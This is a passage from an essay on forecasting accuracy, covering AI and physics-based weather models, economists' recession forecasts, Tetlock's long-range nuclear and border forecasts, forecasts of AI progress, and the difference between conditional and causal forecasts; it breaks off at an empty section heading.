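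The National Hurricane Center's scores provide independent evidence. In the 2025 Atlantic season, DeepMind's model was slightly more accurate than the official forecasts of storm tracks from 12 to 72 hours ahead. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by early September 2026 its track forecasts were more accurate than those of every other publicly available model in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. When Hurricane Isaias formed that October, conventional models first predicted that it would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but the scores from both seasons also favour DeepMind's model.

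### A dispute about record heat

People need warnings most when the weather is extreme, and researchers have disagreed about whether AI models can provide them. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) contrasts two studies. Olivetti and Messori found in 2024 that AI models were slightly better than physics-based models at predicting the most extreme 5% of heat and wind events. Zhang and colleagues concluded in 2026 that physics-based models were better at predicting record heat, cold and wind.

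Much of the disagreement may come from comparing different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 30 or 40 degrees, and the record is 38. A model that minimises the squared error forecasts 35, so it never forecasts a record. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, so it forecasts 40 half of the time. Its expected squared error is 50, twice the other model's 25. But a researcher who looks only at days when the record fell, and counts how many of those records each model forecast, will find that the physics-based model did better.

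*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing probabilistic forecasts with each other. It tests two AI systems and ECMWF's physics-based model on forecasts of heat over land in 2022. The table shows the results for record-breaking temperatures. The skill scores are for forecasts three days ahead, and the last column covers all forecast lengths tested.

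| Forecast | Reduction in Brier score compared with the physics-based model | Records hotter than every run |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based model | – | 39–45% |
| Physics-based model with statistical correction | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen (AI) | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 24% | 9–17% |

This is strong evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but it covers one year and does not include wind or storms. ECMWF has also upgraded its physics-based model since 2022, and a change in November 2024 brought the largest gain in its upper-air ensemble scores since 2011.

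### Prediction without equations

An AI model can score well and still forecast impossible weather. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) compares physics-based, AI and combined models from weather services around the world. All the AI models blur the weather. Ten days ahead, their winds have too little energy in features smaller than about 2,000 kilometres. The Chinese weather service's AI model had the smallest temperature errors beyond day seven because it smoothed away whatever it could not predict. Some AI models have forecast negative rainfall.

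The models in that comparison each gave a single forecast, and most were trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Several weather services now nudge a physics-based model towards an AI model's large-scale forecast. The combined forecast keeps realistic local detail.

If a scientific forecast must follow from a theory of its subject, an AI weather forecast isn't scientific, because nobody derived it from physical laws. But AI forecasting still relies heavily on physics, because forecasters use physics-based models to produce the analyses that AI models learn from and, in most cases, start from. Rasp and colleagues point out that the AI models also inherit the biases in those analyses. WeatherNext 3 also takes in raw satellite images, which reduces its dependence on the analyses but doesn't end it.

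The new models can also reveal gaps in the theory, as Shmueli argued good predictive models should. AI models forecast the tropics impressively well, although their equations don't explicitly represent the interaction between storm clouds and large atmospheric waves that McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues consider the main source of predictability there. Meteorologists still have to find out how. Some have begun to identify how a model represents particular weather patterns internally, but they are far from explaining a forecast.

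Weather forecasting still relies on human judgement. Dan Brown of the National Hurricane Center told AFP that a model's forecast of a storm's track or intensity can change wildly from one run to the next. Specialists decide which models suit each storm and blend them, using aircraft and satellite data to judge the storm's current structure.

### How economists forecast

Economists also use models made of equations, some with thousands of variables. But their equations describe how households and companies have tended to behave, and economists must estimate them from past data. The Dutch economist den Butter (1992) wrote in *Scope and limitations of statistical methods for macroeconomic forecasting* that no professional would publish the computer's first forecast unchanged.

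Economists adjust individual equations in their models by hand, using what they call add-factors. An economist might add television sales in an Olympic year, or cancel the slowdown that the model predicts after a stock market crash because she doesn't believe in it. Lawrence Klein was already doing this in 1953. The method has an advantage over changing the final answer, because the economist must say which equation she distrusts and by how much, and the change then affects everything else in the model. She can also calculate which add-factors would have made last year's forecasts correct and use them to check whether this year's are plausible.

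Den Butter expected economic forecasting to improve more through forecasters' judgement than through better statistics. Models that only extrapolate past data quickly lose their predictive value, and over long horizons they amount to forecasting no change. Weather forecasters also use judgement, but most of their long-run improvement came from better models and data.

### The record on recessions

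The best-known test of economic forecasts is whether they predict recessions. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) examined forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. In 153 cases, a country's economy shrank over a calendar year. The average private-sector forecast had predicted only five of these by April of the year before. Official forecasts were about equally bad.

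This sounds worse than it is, for the same reason that AI models seemed unable to predict record heat. Suppose an economist sees an 80% chance of 2.5% growth and a 20% chance that the economy will shrink by 2%. Her average forecast is:

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × (−2%) = 1.6%

An economist can identify a serious risk of recession and still publish a forecast of healthy growth. Anyone who examines only the years in which recessions happened will count that forecast as a miss. A consensus of such forecasts will rarely show negative growth a year ahead, even if every economist is well calibrated.

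This can't excuse the whole record. An and colleagues found that forecasters still badly underestimated the depth of recessions until the year was almost over, when much of the evidence was already available. The forecasters revised their forecasts too slowly and also missed strong booms.

Economic forecasts can be tested more fairly when they include probabilities. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which began in 1968, asks economists to assign probabilities to ranges of growth and inflation. *Overprecision in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (Campbell and Moore, 2024) found that participants were on average 53% confident in their forecasts but right only 23% of the time. Other evaluations show that the survey's forecasts beat simple extrapolation for the next quarter or so but lose most of that advantage further ahead.

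### Bernanke at the Bank of England

In November 2021 the Bank of England expected British inflation to peak at about 5% the following April. It peaked at 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to examine its methods, and he published *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* in April 2024.

Bernanke found that other central banks and private forecasters had made similar errors. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices, which no economic model could have been expected to predict. But he also found that the Bank's software was outdated and that its main model had serious weaknesses, which staff had tried to make up for with their own adjustments. He recommended replacing or thoroughly revising the model, publishing alternative scenarios, and regularly analysing large forecast errors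 and their causes.

Weather services had made the last of these routine decades earlier. Hand adjustments make that practice harder to introduce, because a forecaster who corrects a faulty equation's output every quarter may produce a reasonable forecast without fixing the equation.

### Explaining the gap

One explanation is that economic forecasts can change their own outcomes. A storm does not turn because someone has forecast its path, but a published warning that a bank will fail can start the run that ruins it. A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Suppose inflation would be 6% if a central bank published nothing, and every percentage point in its published forecast leads officials and companies to act in ways that lower inflation by half a point:

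inflation = 6 − 0.5 × forecast

Suppose a central bank publishes an inflation forecast of 6%, people react to it, and inflation turns out to be 3%. A useful warning then looks like a bad forecast. If the bank had published 4%, people's reaction would have led to inflation of exactly 4%. Grunberg and Modigliani proved in 1954 that a forecast that allows for its own effect exists under fairly general conditions, but the forecaster has to know how people will react in order to find it.

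Such reactions make economic forecasts harder to score, but they explain little of forecasters' failure to predict recessions. If governments had prevented recessions by acting on warnings, those warnings would look like false alarms. However, in 148 of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues studied, the consensus forecast had given no warning.

The amount of feedback explains more of the difference. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues tested 122 forecasts for a single year, starting them three days apart so that each would provide largely separate evidence. An economist who forecasts quarterly growth in one country needs more than 30 years to collect as many outcomes. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since the Second World War. Economists can add other countries, but a worldwide crisis hits many of them at once, so each country provides less separate evidence.

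Economists also know less than weather forecasters about current conditions. Statistical agencies revise their estimates of growth for years, and the committee that dates American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that one had begun in December 2007. Weather forecasting shows how much better information about current conditions can help. Forecasts used to be clearly worse for the Southern Hemisphere, which has more ocean and fewer weather stations, than for the Northern Hemisphere. Bauer and colleagues show that the gap nearly closed after 1999, when forecasters learned to make better use of satellite data. The same laws of physics apply in both hemispheres, so the improvement must have come from the observations and the methods for using them.

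More data would help economists less than meteorologists, because the relationships economists study change over time. Milton Friedman warned of such a change in the relationship between inflation and unemployment, and in 1976 Robert Lucas turned the warning into a general criticism of economic models. People adapt to a new policy, so equations estimated under the old one may not predict the new one's effects. The physical laws that govern the weather do not depend on what people expect. When DeepMind extended WeatherNext's training data back from 1979 to 1959, it gained 20 more years of examples of the same physics. If an economist did the same, much of the added data would come from a time when exchange rates were fixed and hardly any companies owned computers.

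## How far ahead, and on which subjects, can anyone forecast?

Lorenz's work gives meteorologists a reason to expect day-to-day weather forecasts to fail after about two weeks. Nobody has derived a similar limit for politics, so researchers can only measure how accuracy falls as forecasters look further ahead. Most of their measurements cover less than a year.

### From months to years

In the Good Judgment Project, even superforecasters were much less accurate when a question opened than just before it was settled. Tetlock said in 2015 that the tournament had not asked about anything much more than 400 days ahead. In his earlier tournaments, accuracy had fallen close to chance on questions five years ahead.

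Kahneman compared the problem to shuffling cards. The statistician Persi Diaconis found that about seven shuffles randomize an ordered pack. After that, knowing the original order doesn't help predict the next card. Mathematicians can calculate the number of shuffles needed because they know how shuffling works. In politics, some facts may lose their predictive value within weeks, while others, such as which countries can enrich uranium, may keep it for decades.

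Most tested questions close within about a year for practical reasons. IARPA wanted better answers to short-term questions and funded only four years of research. Long-range forecasts also take years to score. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that the ideal study, a series of experiments on many long-range forecasts, would take at least ten years to produce each set of results.

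Optimists list old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists list failures, but such selective lists can't settle the matter. Tetlock's examples include RAND reports from the 1960s, in which experts expected permanent bases on the Moon and a single cure for cancer by now, but did not foresee the internet or the collapse of the Soviet Union.

### Nuclear weapons and borders

Tetlock asked a few long-range questions in 1988 and 1997 as a side project to *Expert Political Judgment*. The last 25-year deadline passed in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) then scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

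Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. In each year they estimated the probability that each of 21 possible nuclear powers, nearly all of them countries, would declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm this with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about borders, such as whether Sudan would break up or the border between Russia and Ukraine would change.

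Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group counted as experts on proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. The others were well-educated generalists. Most people took only about an hour on the nuclear questions and slightly longer on the border questions, and they had to answer in steps of ten percentage points. Their instructions were to round very small probabilities down to zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

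The table gives the Brier scores. The baseline always forecasts the actual frequency of change over each period, which nobody could have known in advance.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear weapons**: frequency of change | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| **Borders**: frequency of change | 10% | 13% | 23% |
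| Experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Every group scored worse on longer forecasts, but so did the baseline, because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. The proliferation experts matched the baseline at five years and had half its error at 25. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the baseline's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25, and the experts did no better than the generalists.

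### The area under the curve

Because rare events become more common over longer periods, researchers need a measure of discrimination that doesn't depend on how common the events are. One such measure is the area under the curve. To draw the curve, a researcher picks a threshold, such as 30%, and treats every forecast at or above it as an alarm. She calculates the share of events that had an alarm (hits) and the share of non-events that had one (false alarms). She repeats this for every threshold and plots the results, with false alarms along the bottom and hits up the side.

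The area under this curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen event received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-event, with ties counting as half. Suppose a forecaster gave 70% and 40% to two countries that acquired nuclear weapons, and 50%, 10%, 10% and 0% to four that didn't. Pairing each country that acquired weapons with each that didn't makes eight pairs. The country that acquired them has the higher forecast in seven, so the area is 7/8, or 0.875. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and ranking every event above every non-event would give 1. The measure ignores calibration, so dividing all six forecasts by ten would leave the area unchanged.

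Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, calculated the area for the long-range forecasts.

| | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, experts and generalists | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The experts could apparently tell future nuclear powers from other countries almost as well 25 years ahead as five years ahead. Even the generalists' 25-year forecasts of proliferation discriminated better than anyone's five-year forecasts of borders.

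These figures depend on very few events. Tetlock and colleagues report that a government acting on every expert forecast of at least 30% would have caught 82% of the proliferation within five years, with false alarms on 4% of non-events. The only proliferation in that period was Pakistan's nuclear test in 1998. Eleven experts had estimated its probability the year before, so the 82% must mean that nine of them gave Pakistan at least 30%. The 25-year figures depend on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test showing that experts beat generalists treats 126 combinations of country, year and period as separate evidence, although many concern the same country.

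### Iran

The average 25-year forecasts show where the experts did better.

| | Experts | Generalists | Acquired declared weapons in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| South Korea | 5% | 10% | No |
| Taiwan | 1% | 7% | No |

Tetlock and his co-authors asked colleagues which countries' histories could plausibly have turned out differently. Iran was the only country that seemed at least moderately plausible as a nuclear power by 2022. If Iran had tested a weapon, the experts' 52% forecast would have scored 0.23 instead of 0.27, and the generalists' 46% would have scored 0.29 instead of 0.21. Lower scores are better, so the experts would have beaten the generalists on Iran instead of losing to them. When the researchers recalculated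 all the scores on this assumption, the experts' overall advantage rose from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. It fell to 0.36 in an imaginary arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya.

So this near miss makes little difference to whether experts beat generalists, but it matters more for judging whether the experts' probabilities were right. Their forecasts for the five leading suspects add up to about three nuclear powers, and there were three. Four, including Iran, would also have been unsurprising. Five countries are too few to show whether 52% should have been 30% or 70%.

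Which group forecast nuclear war better depends on a single outcome. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11% on average, and the generalists put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the experts' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been much worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

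The experts' forecasts of nuclear war were at least consistent with each other. A constant annual risk that adds up to 5% over ten years adds up to 12% over 25 years, 23% over 50 and 40% over 100. The experts' averages were 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%. The generalists gave 13% for ten years, which at a constant risk would mean 29% over 25 years and 75% over 100, but they gave 18% and 42%. They may have expected the danger to fade or failed to adjust for the longer periods. Consistent forecasts can still be wrong, and nobody can score the last of these until 2097.

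### Why expertise helped with one subject

Tetlock and colleagues summarise a suggestion by the political scientist Daniel Treisman that the accuracy of forecasts depends on what he called causal regularity, meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. In his account, expertise helps most when regularity is moderate, because even generalists predict well when it is very high and nobody does when it is very low. Nuclear proliferation seems to fall in this middle range. A country needs certain materials and engineering skills to build a bomb, and its leaders must think that having one is worth the sanctions. Border changes have many more causes, which differ from case to case.

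Regular causes can even make distant events easier to forecast than near ones. Treisman's example is economic development, which may make a country more likely to become democratic eventually without making the year predictable.

Poast adds in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that generalists are likely to underestimate how hard it is to build a nuclear weapon, whereas anyone who follows the news can understand a border dispute. When generalists gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 45% of the time, compared with 23% for experts. Another commentator, Solingen, thought the generalists had relied too much on the theory that threatened states will arm themselves if they can. The generalists' higher forecasts for Saudi Arabia, South Korea and Taiwan fit her account. But all three commentators explained the result after seeing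 it. To test causal regularity, researchers would have to rate how regular a subject is before anyone forecasts it.

Tetlock and his co-authors are cautious about their result. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and they accept that the questions were relatively easy and the period fairly calm. They also admit that comparing experts with generalists on enough subjects will produce some wins by luck. They have proposed a new tournament for 2024 to 2049, but whether it gives the same result will depend partly on the questions. Experts have no advantage on questions anyone can answer, such as whether Norway will build a nuclear bomb, and they would have almost none if every country were as hard to judge as Iran.

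### The Fragile Families Challenge

The border forecasters spent little more than an hour on all their questions, whereas the Fragile Families Challenge tested whether rich data and more elaborate methods would make people's lives predictable. Salganik and colleagues (2020) described the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. A long-running American study had followed more than 4,000 families since a child's birth and recorded almost 13,000 facts about them by the time the child was nine. The organisers gave these data to 160 teams, who could use any method they liked. The teams also saw how half of the families were doing when the child was 15, and had to predict how the other half were doing.

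They predicted six outcomes, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether the family had been evicted. The baseline was a simple formula with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same or a similar outcome at age nine.

The best team for each outcome did only slightly better than this formula. For grades and hardship, the best entries had about 20% less squared error than predicting the average for every family. For the other four outcomes, they had about 5% less.

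The teams may have done badly because their models were poor, because important facts were missing from the data, or because chance decided much of what happened. In Shmueli's breakdown of prediction error, a poor model adds bias or variance, while missing facts and chance both count as noise. Poor models are unlikely to be the main explanation, because teams that used very different methods made similar predictions and large errors on the same families. But the teams had only about 2,000 families with known outcomes to learn from, so a larger study might have helped.

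Separating missing facts from chance is harder. A child's grades may improve because a neighbour starts helping with homework. A survey that asked about neighbours could have recorded this, but no survey at age nine could have recorded a neighbour who moved in two years later. Researchers can find out how much missing facts matter by adding information and checking whether the errors shrink. Satellite data reduced the errors in weather forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere. The proliferation experts forecast the same countries over the same years with less error than the generalists, so chance cannot explain all of the generalists' mistakes. Experts and generalists did equally well on borders, which could mean that chance decides most border changes or that nobody yet knows which facts to look for.

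### Forecasts of AI progress

Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, most of which closed within a year. Questions about AI test whether their skill carries over to another subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the tournament's first 38 questions to be settled, out of 172.

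The table shows the probabilities that participants gave to four AI results that then happened.

| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

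Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress, the superforecasters more so than the experts, but they overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat a simple forecast of no change or one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts may have beaten "no change" but did not beat the trend. The institute explains that these simple rules did well because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events that did not happen.

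The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members it has surveyed regularly since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

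Benjamin Todd, a member of the panel who writes about AI, compared some of its forecasts with what happened. The table's figures come from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026).

| | Typical forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Below 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Below 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
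| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annual revenue (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd chose these examples to support his argument that almost everyone underestimated AI, so they are not a fair sample of the panel's questions. He also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now. But the errors on the two tests are too large to explain by his choice of questions.

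### The Millennium Problem

The Millennium Problems are famous mathematical questions, each with a prize of $1 million. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. The panel's median expert was more optimistic and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year.

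One of the Millennium Prize Problems concerns the equations of fluid flow. In June, *The million-dollar race to 'blow up' math's hardest equations* (Howlett, 2026) reported new results that cast doubt on AI's promise for solving it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had found a proof (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). A forecast of 5% therefore scored 0.90, close to the worst possible Brier score.

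Alexander calls AI an anomaly because methods that work on other subjects seem to fail on it every year. He also reports that some experts see no problem. A few misses do not show that a method is broken, and people hear much more about unlikely events that happen than about those that don't.

But one miss on an extreme forecast is stronger evidence than Trump's victory was against a forecast of 50%. Suppose someone was 90% sure that 5% was the right forecast for the Millennium Problem, and thought that otherwise it should have been 50%. After the proof, her odds would be:

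(9/1) × (0.05/0.5) = 0.9 to 1, or 47%

She should now slightly doubt the forecasters, but how much depends on the alternative she considered. If she had thought the right forecast might be 10% instead of 50%, she would still be 82% sure that the original 5% was right.

Shared luck is a problem again with the four misses from the 2022 tournament, because faster progress in language models probably caused all of them. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000. If they always happened together, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Even that is low, and the later forecasts were mostly wrong in the same direction, so there is good evidence that forecasters have underestimated technical progress in AI. This shows much less about how they will do in future.

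### Why forecasters expected less

Forecasters usually do well on political questions by assuming that change is rare. That assumption works less well for a technology that improves every few months. Todd attributes his errors partly to uncertainty about which trend to follow. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also overlooked that when scores grow by doubling, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

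He thinks his forecasts improved once he corrected both mistakes, but others have found it hard to keep up with AI progress. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) forecast in mid-January how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, and by early March the forecast already looked too low.

On at least one AI question, superforecasters predicted faster progress than experts or the public. In a panel survey published in February 2026, they expected AI to beat their own score on ForecastBench by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public said 2033. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of them thought such a win would mean little, partly because developers enter new systems every two weeks and one might eventually pass the mark by luck. By July the best systems were statistically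 level with the superforecasters, which makes 2028 look like a better forecast than 2030 or 2033.

The 2022 tournament was designed partly to find out whether people who forecast the next few years well can also be trusted about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100, so their records give no reason to prefer a high estimate to a low one. The next large group of questions will close in 2030, when the institute can repeat the comparison with forecasts made eight years ahead.

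## Do accurate forecasts tell decision-makers what they need?

In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock's proliferation experts could tell most future nuclear powers from other countries 25 years ahead. But an official who read their average forecast for Iran, 52%, would not have learned whether sanctions made an Iranian bomb more or less likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede a wide "rigor-relevance gap" between what forecasters offer and what specialists in world politics need.

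### Why scored questions are narrow

Accurate forecasts can fall short of what decision-makers need partly because scoring requires written rules for settling each question. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, gives the example of whether competition between the United States and China will intensify over the next five years. To settle that question, people would have to agree on what counts as competition and how to weigh a tariff against a naval patrol. A question about the average US tariff on Chinese goods on a given date has a clear answer, but tariffs could fall while relations got worse in every other way.

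Poast, who commented on the nuclear and border forecasts, objects instead that a good theory of politics doesn't give a plain yes or no, because its answer depends on conditions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to violence on a scale it had not seen since 1945, but a footnote explained that he was assuming NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and the western and central European powers did not go back to war with each other. The forecast looks wrong if the footnote is ignored, but Poast concludes that it seems to have been quite accurate.

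Nobody can score a forecast of what would happen if NATO dissolved unless NATO does dissolve. Peace with NATO in place fits Mearsheimer's view, but it fits equally well with the view that Europe would have stayed peaceful without NATO. Popper thought that most scientific predictions were conditional, but physicists can often create the conditions and see what happens.

Poast is right about what officials need, though. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a crowd giving Iran a 30% chance of officially becoming a nuclear power within a year. Doves want to ease the sanctions Iran most resents, while hawks want tighter sanctions and an ultimatum. A hawk might put the chance of an Iranian bomb at 45% after easing and 15% after an ultimatum, and a dove might say the reverse. If the two policies are equally likely, both would forecast 30% overall and get the same Brier score, while giving opposite advice.

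Tetlock and three co-authors pointed out in 2014 that all else is never equal outside a laboratory. If the government issues the ultimatum and Iran tests a weapon, the hawk can say that something else changed, or that the policy almost worked. So even a long record of scored forecasts on questions like the first one may not show whose policy advice to follow.

### Many small questions about a large one

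One remedy is to break a large question into small ones that forecasters can answer. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, used this method to study the future relationship between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley. CSET interviewed and surveyed 17 people with a stake in that relationship and divided them into those who expected it to improve over five years and those who expected it to stay the same or get worse. It then asked both groups and a crowd of nearly 400 forecasters to forecast measurable quantities that might affect the relationship or reflect its state.

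The two groups differed clearly on three of these. The optimists expected higher revenue for the big technology companies, larger Pentagon contracts for them, and fewer Americans with low confidence in the military. On all three, the crowd sided with the pessimists. CSET suggests using a crowd as a neutral third party when a dispute about a large question stems from different forecasts on smaller ones.

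The optimists and pessimists also disagreed about the effect of a stronger American technology sector. Nearly half of the optimists thought it would improve the relationship, and none of the pessimists did. A crowd forecast of the sector's strength can't settle a disagreement about the effects of that strength.

*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2021) proposed combining probabilities with scenario planning, in which experts describe several plausible futures without saying how likely each one is. CSET's forecasting site used a version of this, set out in *Future Indices*, which starts from three five-year scenarios for technology and security. The scenarios differ in how tense US-China relations become and how well the AI industry does. The researchers listed early signs of each scenario, chose one or more measurable quantities for each sign, and asked the crowd to forecast them.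 Officials can then see which scenario best fits the near-term forecasts. But somebody still has to choose the signs and decide how much each one matters, and no score tests those choices directly.

Researchers can at least measure how much a small question matters to people interested in a larger one. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a war within ten years at 20%. She thinks a certain treaty has a 50% chance of lapsing, and would change her forecast to 30% if it did and 10% if it didn't. Learning whether the treaty lapsed would change her forecast by ten percentage points either way, an average squared change of 0.01. An assassination might raise her forecast to 60%, but if she gives it only a 1% chance, the average squared change is just 0.0016. The treaty is a better subject for a forecast question because she is likely to learn more from its outcome. The largest possible value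 is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, for a question that settled whether there would be a war, so the treaty question provides about 6% of the maximum and the assassination question about 1%.

The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind to test what it calls conditional trees. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters about which events would change their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then turned the answers into 75 forecast questions. Eight skilled forecasters estimated how much the results of some of these questions, and of ten popular AI questions from forecasting platforms, would change their minds. Among questions that close by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = 0.025).

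Even so, the best of them provided only about 6% of the maximum, and the best question from a platform provided less than 0.3%. The result also depends on eight people's guesses about how they would react to news. When the first questions close in 2030, the institute can check whether these people change their minds as much as they expected, but that won't show whether they were right to do so.

### Conditional forecasts and causal ones

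A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event given another, but it does not estimate cause and effect. It therefore may not show an official what each choice would lead to, even though it looks like a more direct way to help her.

Suppose the economy is weak before half of all elections. The opposition wins 80% of the time when the economy is weak and 20% of the time when it is strong. A recession follows in 60% of weak economies and 10% of strong ones, whoever wins. The table shows what happens in 1,000 elections.

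| | Opposition wins | Government wins |
|---|---|---|
| Weak economy | 400 cases, 240 recessions | 100 cases, 60 recessions |
| Strong economy | 100 cases, 10 recessions | 400 cases, 40 recessions |
| Total | 500 cases, 250 recessions (50%) | 500 cases, 100 recessions (20%) |

Even if the winner of an election has no effect on the economy, a perfect forecaster might give a recession a 50% chance if the opposition wins and 20% if the government wins, because an opposition victory is evidence that the economy was already weak. A voter who read these numbers might wrongly conclude that the opposition causes recessions.

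To find the causal effect, a forecaster has to compare the two winners while keeping the same mix of economies:

0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%

The answer is 35% for both. The mistake can reverse the advice. If electing the opposition lowered the chance of recession by five percentage points in every economy, the causal figures would be 30% under the opposition and 35% under the government. The conditional forecasts would be 45% under the opposition and 20% under the government, so the better choice would look much worse.

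Prediction markets share this problem. An exchange can offer a contract on a recession that refunds everyone if the opposition loses the election. Traders would be right to price this contract at 50 cents, because they are paid for what happens after opposition victories. An investor deciding what to buy on the morning after the election needs that number, but a voter needs to know how much an opposition victory would change the chance of a recession.

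Alexander reports that researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest building a causal forecast out of many conditional ones. A forecaster could estimate the chance of recession for each winner in weak economies and again in strong ones, then add other factors, such as whether the country is at war. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for people but manageable for an AI system. At least one company is already trying something similar, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works.

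The method works only if the list includes everything important that affects both the election and the economy, and leaves out anything the winner changes. If a new government raises taxes and this causes a recession, comparing only cases with the same tax rate would hide the harm. Choosing the list therefore requires a theory of what causes what, which forecasters often don't need for ordinary questions.

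Commercial AI forecasters now sell forecasts of what would happen if the world turned out a certain way, and of what would happen if the customer made a certain choice, such as which supplier to hire. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* tells customers to use a different function for each. Forecasts about choices are harder to check, because a customer who hires one supplier never learns how the other would have performed.

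Even experts' conditional forecasts are easy to misread. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts thought extinction more than twice as likely if AI systems took away many people's rights or access to money by 2030 than if they didn't. A reader asked why, since such a shock might push governments to act and reduce the danger. The event would be evidence that AI is dangerous, but it could still make people safer than they would otherwise have been. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another study had expected disasters with many deaths to lower the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

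### Replaying history

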